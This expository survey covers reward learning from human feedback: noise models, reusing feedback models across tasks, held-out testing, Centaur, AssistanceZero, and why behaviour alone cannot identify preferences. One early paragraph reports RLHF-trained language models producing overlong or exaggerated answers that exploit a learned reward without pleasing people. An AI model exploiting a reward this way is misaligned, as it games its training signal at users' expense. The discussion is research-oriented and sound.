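Learning from several kinds of feedback together can also help. In one test, *MAVRL* (2026) did this while deliberately using a wrong model for one kind at a time, and the other kinds compensated for most of the errors. This works when the kinds of feedback have different weaknesses. If the person demonstrates the route to the bottom and also says she prefers it because she doesn't know about the top reward, both kinds of feedback lead to the same wrong answer.

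An automatic measure of uncertainty can also miss an error in the feedback model. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a method that estimates a quantity depending on the person's reward and calculates how wrong the estimate could be, given the feedback so far. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the estimate was 0.2, the true value was 0.39 and the limit on the error was 0.82. More feedback would tighten the limit, but it covers only the rewards that fit the feedback under the assumed model. If that model is wrong, the true reward may not be among them.

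Errors in an inferred reward do become visible in some systems. When developers train a language model on a reward learned from comparisons, the model may produce repetitive, overlong or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward can fit the existing comparisons well and still be unreliable for the answers that training steers the model toward. The engineer can notice this kind of error, as with a written reward, because the system does something that no person demonstrated or would want. However, the error is harder to correct because the reward is a large network, not lines of code that the engineer can read and edit.

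Errors in a written reward can also stay hidden, as with the forgotten flower bed and the small crash penalties. But the designer can calculate what a written reward gives for a crash and compare it with what people would accept. To check an inferred reward in the same way, the engineer needs cases where they already know the person's true reward. The tile experiment had such cases because the researchers set the reward by paying participants two cents a point.

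## Using one feedback model for many tasks

The reward function for the diamond robot is useless for any other job. Suppose its user next wants it to weed her flower bed, and the robot has to learn whether to keep the daisies or the clover. The designer would have to write a new reward function by hand, but could reuse the table of answers by keeping its numbers and changing only the words. If people compare, correct and demonstrate in much the same way whatever they want, a designer has to specify the model of their feedback only once.

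The numbers in the table may be wrong for the new task, though. She can tell a diamond from a rock, but if she often confuses the two plants, she might name the right one only six times in ten instead of nine. Two answers of "daisies" would then justify a probability of 0.69 for daisies, but the old table would give 0.99.

### When the work pays for itself

Let *f* be the time it takes to write the feedback model once, *a* the time to adapt it to each new task and collect the data, and *r* the time to write a reward for one task by hand. For *n* tasks the two approaches cost f + na and nr, which are equal when

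$$n = \frac{f}{r - a}$$

If, for illustration, f = 40 days, r = 5 and a = 1, the feedback model starts to save time after 10 tasks. With a = 4, it starts to save time after 40 tasks, and if a is as large as r, it never does. For 20 tasks, the feedback model would take 60 days with a = 1 and 120 days with a = 4, compared with 100 days for writing rewards.

The time needed to adapt the model matters more here than the time needed to build it. When a = 4, halving f lowers the break-even point from 40 tasks to 20, while cutting a to 1 lowers it to 10. Faster reward-writing raises the break-even point. If language models that draft rewards reduced r to 2 days, a designer with a = 1 would again need 40 tasks.

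The sum counts only working time and assumes that both approaches give equally good results. A mistake in a shared feedback model affects all 20 tasks, but the designer has to correct it only once.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The most general case for reuse is *reward-rational choice*, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as choices. The designer supplies the options and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. If the reward is the only thing that connects the pieces of feedback, their probabilities multiply, even when the pieces are of different kinds:

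$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid \Theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i R_\Theta(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta_i R_\Theta(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

The framework covers many kinds of feedback, even a hand-written reward. The reward's author chose it from the rewards they might have written, and it stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment. So a reward tested only in a garden without flowers is no evidence that flowers are worthless. The framework can also be used to design new kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues imagine asking a person to pick the best stretch of a run. The options are all the stretches of that length, and each one stands for itself, which completes the model.

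But all the kinds of feedback share only the formula. The designer has to set everything with a subscript *i*: the options C, the grounding ψ and the noise level β. The options and the grounding are trivial to set for comparisons. For most other feedback the options are implicit, and Freedman and colleagues showed that a wrong guess about them can reverse what the robot learns.

Groundings can depend on the task just as much. People tend to praise or scold a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected, so in the framework a scolding means that the expected run was better than the actual one. If a user scolds the robot for delivering one diamond when she expected two, that doesn't mean she dislikes diamonds. The designer needs to know what she expected in order to interpret the scolding, and her expectations change from task to task. For instructions, the designer needs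 a list of the behaviours that fit each sentence, as well as the other sentences the user might have used. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Researchers disagree about what a person chooses when she gives a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues treat it as one choice among all possible runs. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat it as a series of choices, one for each action, because nobody can choose a whole run in advance when chance affects what happens. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does the same. The difference may not matter much on dry ground, but on ice a user can steer towards a diamond and slide into a rock. Only the second model takes into account that she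 did not choose the rock.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) put much of the framework into practice. They generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description for ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving, and trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. The same methods worked in many of the environments, and in three of them some kinds of feedback led to agents as good as the experts. In others, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions were generally the most useful, but demonstrations were better for a swimming robot. A program produced all the feedback from the true reward, so the experiment shows that the methods are reusable if people behave as assumed. It did not test whether they do, and Metz and colleagues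 call for studies with people to find suitable noise levels for each kind of feedback.

### How noise varies with the kind of feedback

Pointing at a diamond is easier than steering a robot to it. Suppose the user points with β = 1 but steers with an awkward joystick, with β = 0.2. She points to a diamond once, then twice steers the robot to a rock. Each choice between a diamond worth +1 and a rock worth −1 shifts the log odds by 2β, so her pointing adds 2 in favor of diamonds and her steering adds 0.8 in favor of rocks. Starting from even odds, the robot should assign probability 0.77 to her wanting diamonds. If the designer uses β = 1 for both tasks, the steering adds 4 in favor of rocks and the probability falls to 0.12.

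Ghosal and colleagues tell a person what to want, record her feedback and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. Then they use that β to infer rewards they don't know. In simulations, 20 pieces of feedback were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried this with seven people, who moved a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrations were deliberately hard, with slippery controls and a marker that moved six times a second, but people could take as long as they liked over comparisons. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four and then used it to infer the one left out. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations and helped most when the system could select the kind of feedback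 it received. It made no significant difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly.

This is direct evidence that a noise level can carry over from some rewards to another, and it took little time to collect, at about 45 minutes per session. But the grid and the controls stayed the same, so the study doesn't show that a β fitted on coloured tiles would be right for steering a car.

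Simulations of biased people suggest that whether a fitted β carries over to other tasks depends on the bias. The best β was much the same for every reward when people were short-sighted, but it varied much more when they were optimists, and for optimists the fitted value did no better than assuming β = 1. In the study's model, an optimist exaggerates the chance of an outcome more when she values it more, so how irrational she looks depends on what she wants. The fitted β did well for people who were both short-sighted and preoccupied with the most intense moments. The loss was 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.05 with the correct model of both biases, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random.

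A designer who can't measure β should guess low, according to Ghosal and colleagues. If the user delivers a single rock by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 0.2 lowers the probability it assigns to diamonds from 0.5 to 0.40. A robot that assumes β = 1 lowers it to 0.12, and one that assumes β = 5 lowers it to 0.00005. If the user makes no mistakes, a low β only makes the robot learn more slowly.

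The advice is less safe when the robot decides what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons were more informative later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better kind of feedback depends on β, with comparisons more informative when people are noisy and demonstrations more informative when they are careful. A robot that underestimates how well someone answers comparisons may keep asking for poor demonstrations.

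### How it varies with people and questions

People use even a simple rating scale differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot arm's attempts to reach a target. They spread their ratings very differently, and some used fewer grades than others. The rewards learned from their ratings were still almost as good as those learned from simulated ratings, so this kind of variation needn't do much harm if the learning method allows for it.

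Feedback also depends on how the question is laid out. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers written by language models, showing some annotators one answer at a time and others two side by side. The two sets of ratings disagreed about which answer was better, or whether either was, for 58 per cent of 500 pairs. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two answers together. If so, the layout changes what people are judging, and a different β won't correct for that.

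People also differ in which kinds of feedback they give. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) cites an experiment in which users taught a robot arm two tasks by ranking its movements or pushing it into position. The mix of rankings and pushes varied by user and by task. This variation complicates another idea from Jeon and colleagues, that a robot could learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. Switching the robot off instead of nudging it suggests that the robot was doing something very wrong, but much less strongly if the user never nudges.

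Expertise can change the noise level in a person's feedback from one question to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a famous example in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone trained in statistics may well get it right. But experts have biases of their own, such as doctors' tendency to stick too closely to the first diagnosis.

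Horter and colleagues therefore give every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias explains the person's choice, and

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D)\big)$$

where *t* is the threshold at which the choice begins to lose much of its weight and *k* sets how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. They trained language models on data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer, and the models became less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained in the usual way.

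The labels were simulated, and the method needs setting up again for new tasks. Horter and colleagues say that k and t may change with the dataset and the group of annotators, and they choose both using questions with known answers. They also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases the language model's judgements went in the wrong direction. More fundamentally, a judge can recognise the mistake about Linda because logic determines the right answer, but no similar rule determines whether a user who asked for rocks misspoke.

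A designer can also keep one model for everybody and adjust a small part of it for each person. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) does this for people who correct a car's steering. A shared network learns how corrections go wrong, and a short list of numbers describes each person's style. For a new person, the network stays fixed, and the numbers start at the average of earlier participants and are adjusted using a few practice tasks. These tasks need known correct answers. The method assumes that each task has one best solution, the shortest route, so it would treat a user's preference for a scenic route as bad steering.

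### Learning a person's biases across tasks

A system could try to learn how people go wrong, rather than being told, by watching the same person do many tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled a person as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that takes a world and a reward and produces behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, and the system learns both the reward and the planner from the person's behaviour.

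Because behaviour alone doesn't determine reward, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. She could still be a contrarian who consistently acts against her own reward, so they also assume either that the system knows her reward in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

The shared assumption is hard to define precisely. In his interview with Filan, Shah says that he couldn't formally define "the same planner", because a single rule can contain a separate clause for every environment. In practice, his team used one neural network and relied on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules. Likewise, claiming that a feedback model is "the same" across tasks means little without some limit on how complicated the model can be.

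The experiments used simulated people on grids with seven rewarded squares. The six kinds of planner were an optimal one, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresees its own temptations. Each had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The system received 8,000 demonstrations for each. When some of the rewards were known, it learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When the planner was assumed to be near-optimal, the system started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

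The table gives the average share of the maximum reward, in per cent, that an agent earned by pursuing the inferred reward.

| How the system models the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
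| Network that learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that learns the planner from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning algorithm, built for an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from using a neural network to imitate planning. Their results support this conclusion only for people whose behaviour isn't noisy. For an optimal person, the exact algorithm earned 98 per cent and the network that knew some rewards earned 87. With noisy people, the exact algorithm did about half as well as the learned planners, so a flexible model still has an advantage when the designer doesn't know how noisy people are.

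The network that learned from scratch shows that predictions can transfer to a new environment even when the inferred reward is almost worthless. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, its predictions transferred better than any other method's. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started near optimal.

No real person took part in the experiments, and no one would give 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each. Shah later considered Boltzmann rationality a reasonable default, because it assigns some probability to every action and a higher probability to better ones. He still expects systems that use it to treat people's systematic errors as evidence of what those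 people want.

### Training people to fit the model

If people's habits differ between tasks, a designer can try to change them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people to compare clips by regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, and then asked them for comparisons in a different domain. Rewards learned from their answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from an untrained group's answers.

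This tests transfer between tasks, and the reward itself improved. But the trained group's answers didn't fit the regret model significantly better than the other group's, so it isn't clear that the training worked by making people follow the model. A designer would also have to count the training in f if it lasts, or in a if people need it again for each task.

### What has to be set again

On this evidence, the shape of a feedback model is generic and most of its contents aren't.

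| Part of the model | Where it can stay the same | When to set it again |
|---|---|---|
| Choice formula and rule for combining feedback | All the kinds of feedback above | When people follow a habit that the formula treats as noise |
| Noise level | Different rewards with the same task and controls | New kind of feedback, new controls, new group of people or unfamiliar subject |
| Options | Comparisons, where the designer shows them | Most demonstrations, corrections and instructions |
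| What each option stands for | Comparisons of complete outcomes | Instructions, praise and anything that depends on how the world works |
| Systematic biases | Similar tasks, at best | New domains, where people use different rules of thumb |

The reply to the critics is therefore strongest for comparisons of complete outcomes that people understand. The designer already knows the options and can estimate the noise level, a single number, in a short session, so *a* in the break-even sum could plausibly be close to one day. For demonstrations and instructions, somebody has to work out again what the person could have done and what she meant by it, so *a* could easily approach the time it takes to write the reward.

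To measure the noise, the designer still needs cases where they know what the person wants, and Ghosal and colleagues concede that telling people what to want may be hard in other settings. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, since having two tickets instead of one exactly doubles the chance of winning. The designer then knows the reward without assuming that twice the money is twice as good.

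Even a model of how people make comparisons doesn't work equally well for every subject. A rater who cooks every day may know very little law. If the developers of a language model use the same β for her choices between contracts as for her choices between recipes, the system will give her guesses about contracts as much weight as her informed choices about recipes.

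## Testing a feedback model on held-out human data

A designer who reuses a feedback model for a new task can check whether it still fits, because the model predicts observable behavior. The diamond robot's table implies that a user who wants diamonds will say so nine times in ten when the robot asks the open question. The designer can test this by asking some users the question and counting their answers.

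A written reward, such as +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, may be right or wrong for a given user, but on its own it doesn't predict anything she will say or do. To check it, the designer would have to show her some outcomes, ask which she prefers and compare her answers with the scores. This test assumes that she tends to pick the outcome that is better for her, which is itself a small feedback model.

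### How the test works

The designer collects feedback and keeps some of it back before fitting the model, since a flexible model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. The usual score is again the log loss, this time based on the probability that the model gave to what each person actually did:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(D_i \mid \Theta_i, S_i, A_i)$$

A lower loss is better. Suppose the held-out users all want diamonds, and 80 per cent of their answers are "diamonds". The table gives that answer a probability of 0.9, so its loss is −0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.545. Giving each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Giving "diamonds" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.500, the lowest possible for a fixed probability. The table is therefore better than guessing, but it gives "diamonds" too high a probability. Counting correct predictions would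 not reveal this error, because a model with 0.8 and a model with 0.9 both predict "diamonds" every time.

Random guessing is the weakest useful baseline. The designer should also compare the feedback model with one that uses only how common each answer is, and with one that predicts people will repeat their last answer. A feedback model that can't beat these baselines may have captured nothing about how people's answers depend on what they want.

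The held-out data should resemble the robot's future work. If the robot will meet new users, the designer should hold back every answer from some people. If it will do new tasks, the designer should hold back whole tasks. The user in the weeding example names the right stone nine times in ten but the right plant only six times in ten. A model fitted on stones has a loss of 0.325 on new answers about stones and 0.984 on answers about plants, which is worse than predicting at even odds. A designer who held back people but not tasks wouldn't have found the problem with plants.

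Language models that simulate people have failed in a similar way. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated survey answers closely matched real ones when the models could infer them from past surveys, but not when the questions were about a new subject, support for the war in Ukraine. In the paper's own tests, simulated users also clicked on different parts of websites and apps than real users did.

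### Comparing two models on the same answers

Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model, compared it with partial return using preferences from real people. Participants watched clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After filtering, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The researchers divided these into ten parts, fitted the models on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

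| Model | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column is the exponential of minus the loss, which is a kind of average. The regret model predicted better, although neither model did much better than a coin toss. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable because participants could answer that they had no preference, and each such answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss of any model in the table. There was little room for overfitting, since the researchers fitted only one number per model, the scale of the rewards.

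Because the researchers knew the true payoffs, they could also check the inferred rewards. They hid the dollar amounts from the learning system, inferred a reward from people's answers under each model, and measured how much a driver optimizing that reward would earn under the true payoffs. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer answers, the regret model did so more often. The better predictor therefore also led to better rewards here. In Milli and Dragan's experiment with coloured tiles, by contrast, a model that predicted people fairly well led to worse inferences.

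The filtering is less reassuring. Knox and colleagues removed participants who did badly on questions about the task or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That was sensible, because they had told every participant that hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars. A designer whose users bring their own goals can't filter the data this way, because a strange answer may reflect inattention or unusual goals.

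### A model of ten million choices

The feedback models so far consist of a formula and a few numbers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to predict people's choices. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on them to produce a model called Centaur.

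Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the held-out participants' behaviour better than models that psychologists had built for each task. They then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data. One kept a familiar task but changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a gambling task that had two in training. The last tested logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training data.

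| Held-out data | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

These are log losses, comparable only within a row because the experiments offered different choices. An earlier version of the work, *Centaur* (2024), mentions six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, in which Centaur also did well.

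Centaur appeals to designers because nobody had to list people's biases to build it. Several groups have questioned what its scores mean, but it would be a strong answer to the critics if predicting held-out choices were all that mattered.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that Centaur sees a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to a second machine for 47 plays. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if the same model has to play by itself, it never switches machines.

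Centaur had predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than the original Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices on a task of this kind, in which the better machine changes after 50 turns, it adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

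The two groups disagree on a third task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself on this task, and found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more turns. The groups looked at different statistics, so both findings may be correct, but a designer can't assume that a model matching people on one statistic will match them on another.

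*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks where it predicts people especially well, with the instructions either removed or replaced by an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When only the choices were left, it beat them on two. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it does use them, but much of its success comes from patterns in the choices, a problem that matters even more for reward learning.

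In most of these experiments, the instructions play the role of Θ by telling people what to aim for. A feedback model whose predictions don't depend on Θ is useless for inferring rewards, however accurate it is. Suppose a user has said "diamonds" in nine of her last ten answers, and a model therefore predicts that she will say it again with probability 0.9. If she continues to say it nine times in ten, the model's loss is 0.325, the same as the table's. But the model predicts the same probability whether she wants diamonds or rocks, so under this model her answers are as uninformative as replies to the leading question.

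Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A feedback model has to do more than predict, because the robot uses it to infer what a person wants from their answer. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also warns against treating a good fit to behaviour as evidence that a model works the way people do.

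Researchers who want to use simulated participants still rely on data from real ones. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes Centaur as a source of artificial data but requires that any simulator be "continually calibrated against held-out human data". *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) builds theories from Centaur's simulated participants and then evaluates those theories on ten experiments with people.

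### When the best predictor isn't the best stand-in

A human model has to run by itself when a designer uses it to train an assistant, because the assistant practises with the model instead of a user. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The player knows which house to build, and the assistant has to infer it from the player's actions. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so nobody could write out a table.

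To choose a human model, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Each person saw the required house as a transparent blueprint over the game, so the researchers knew the reward. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The researchers then scored eight models on how well each predicted people's actions and how fast each built houses by itself. The table shows four of them.

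| Model of the player | Loss, people building alone | House complete after 5 minutes | House complete after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner with some randomness | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Planner that looks ahead (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator of the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitator combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

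The reinforcement learner approximates Boltzmann rationality, the default in reward learning, and it predicted people's actions very badly. Its loss of 12.23 corresponds to giving their actual actions a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and a uniform guess among 20,000 would have a loss of only 9.9. The learner did worse because it gave high probability to fast, efficient building, and people didn't build that way. A noisier version would have had a lower loss, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular model than against Boltzmann models in general.

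The imitator predicted best but built only about half as much as people did in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. Once the imitator makes a move that no person made, it is in a situation that isn't in the recordings, and its next move is likely to be worse. Adding planning made its predictions slightly less accurate but brought its pace close to people's.

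The researchers chose the combined human model and tested the assistant with real players. Players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. So the human model was good enough for its purpose, even though the recordings came from only five people and another model had a better held-out score.

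### Good predictions with the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a model with the wrong reward can score better on prediction. Someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 days. A model in which she is working towards the goal could be right on all 100, but small errors in how it represents her plan can easily make it wrong on more than one day.

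With invented numbers, suppose the model that gets her goal right gives a probability of 0.97 to what she does on each of the 100 days, for a total loss of 3.05. The model that assumes she enjoys boring work gives 0.999 on each of the first 99 days and 0.1 on the last, for a total of 2.40. The second model has the lower loss, but an assistant that relied on it would give her more boring work.

A model that correctly captures someone's goal may not predict best in practice, even though one might expect understanding the goal to improve many small predictions. Steinhardt and Evans cite a precedent from language modelling. For a long time, models that only track which words tend to follow which predicted text better than models based on grammar, although linguists had expected the opposite.

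The designer can still expose this error with a held-out task that includes a shortcut to the goal, because the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans also suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, here the one for day 100, and concentrating on getting those right. Both remedies work only if there is a situation in which the two models predict different behaviour.

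### Why no amount of held-out data is enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove that there are always wrong models that predict the same behaviour as the right one in every situation. Like Shah and colleagues, they describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. They assume the system has the best possible data, a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so it predicts her perfectly and observing her further would add nothing.

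A planner p and a reward R explain her behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that such a planner exists for any behaviour and any reward. The proof takes one line, since p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward. They add an earlier result about how much the robot can lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever the robot does, there is a reward for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice of behaviour and reward would lose.

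Many problems in science have this form, because infinitely many rules fit any set of observations. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which is to choose the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They show that preferring short programs doesn't solve the problem.

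Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If p and R explain her behaviour, so do −p and −R. A program that describes the true pair needs only two extra minus signs to describe the opposite pair, so the two programs are almost equally long. The system therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

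In the running example, the answers of a user who says "diamonds" nine times in ten have at least these explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Predicted share of "diamonds" | Held-out loss | What the robot should fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Names what she wants nine times in ten (β = 1.1) | 0.9 | 0.325 | Diamonds |
| Rocks | Names the opposite nine times in ten (β = −1.1) | 0.9 | 0.325 | Rocks |
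| Nothing | Says "diamonds" nine times in ten from habit | 0.9 | 0.325 | Nothing |

All three explanations have the same loss on any held-out set, and testing on other tasks doesn't distinguish them either. If she usually says "daisies" in the flower bed, the first explanation becomes that she wants diamonds and daisies and chooses well, and the second becomes that she wants rocks and clover and chooses badly.

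The explanation from habit, in which the planner contains all of her behaviour and the reward is zero, is an example of what Mindermann and Armstrong call a degenerate pair. In another degenerate pair, the reward is 1 whenever she does what she actually does, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, she never makes a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that pairs like these are among the simplest that fit her behaviour, since they need little more than a description of that behaviour.

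They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong explanations. They argue for this informally. The true pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so a description of her behaviour doesn't settle which of her choices are mistakes.

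Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every alternative is very long. To exclude such cases, Mindermann and Armstrong consider only "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as negation have short programs. This assumption seems fair for the minus signs, which are enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity even if the conjecture about the true pair is wrong.

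Hardly anyone would take the contrarian explanation seriously, and a designer can rule it out by requiring β to be positive. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of requirement a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what counts as a mistake and no observation of behaviour can establish it. Here the designer can write it in one line as part of the prior.

Other cases need much more. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would start again. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many situations. Most people would still say that he is addicted and that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They know this from experience of addiction and of what people tend to value, and that knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

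The critics are right that testing can't replace every judgement the designer has to make, but they would also need to show that these judgements are as hard to write down as the reward. For the robot, they clearly take little work. For Bob, the designer's assumption has to distinguish an addiction from a strong preference, and writing that down would solve much of the problem of specifying what is good for Bob.

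### Telling people what to want

An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the reward. Suppose they pay some users a dollar for each diamond the robot delivers and charge them a dollar for each rock, and do the reverse for an equal number of other users. They now know Θ for every answer. If people name the stone they are paid for nine times in ten, the losses are:

| Model | Users paid for diamonds | Users paid for rocks | Average |
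|---|---|---|---|
| She names what she wants nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| She names the opposite nine times in ten | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| She says "diamonds" nine times in ten from habit | 0.325 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The test now separates models that were indistinguishable before. Assigning only one reward wouldn't have been enough, because the model based on habit does as well as the correct one for users paid for diamonds. A designer could take the same precaution with a model like Centaur by running an experiment under two opposite sets of instructions and checking that the model's predictions change as people's choices do.

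Some studies assign participants a reward or goal, so the researchers know what people are trying to achieve. Knox and colleagues used dollar amounts, Laidlaw and colleagues used a blueprint, and Ghosal and colleagues assigned rewards to coloured tiles. This method lets researchers measure how noisy people's feedback is, compare regret with partial return as models of preference, and check whether the inferred reward matches the one they assigned.

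The theorem still holds in the laboratory, since a participant who keeps earning money might hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. The experimenter therefore still has to make a normative assumption, that people who are paid for diamonds want diamonds. This assumption is mild, and the experimenter can make it safer by paying more and by checking that participants understood the rules. The method replaces a disputed assumption about how to interpret people's behaviour in general with a much less disputed one about a particular payment.

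This also answers part of Christiano's argument about mistakes. When the experimenter sets the payoffs, we can count a choice as a mistake if it earns less than an alternative the person knew about, without needing a general theory of rationality.

### Goals that nobody assigned

After the laboratory test, the designer gives the feedback model to a robot whose users have their own goals. The designer has to assume that people give feedback about their own goals the same way they do about assigned ones, and can't test this assumption in the laboratory.

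A feedback model that predicts people well when they pursue assigned goals may not do so when they pursue their own. An assigned goal is explicit, numerical and fixed for the whole session. Laidlaw and colleagues' players could see the finished house before they placed a block, while someone building her own house may decide on the roof only after seeing the walls. She may also care more than a paid participant and so make fewer careless errors. Some mistakes arise only with real goals. For example, we can't learn how Bob behaves around cigarettes by paying him a dollar for each diamond.

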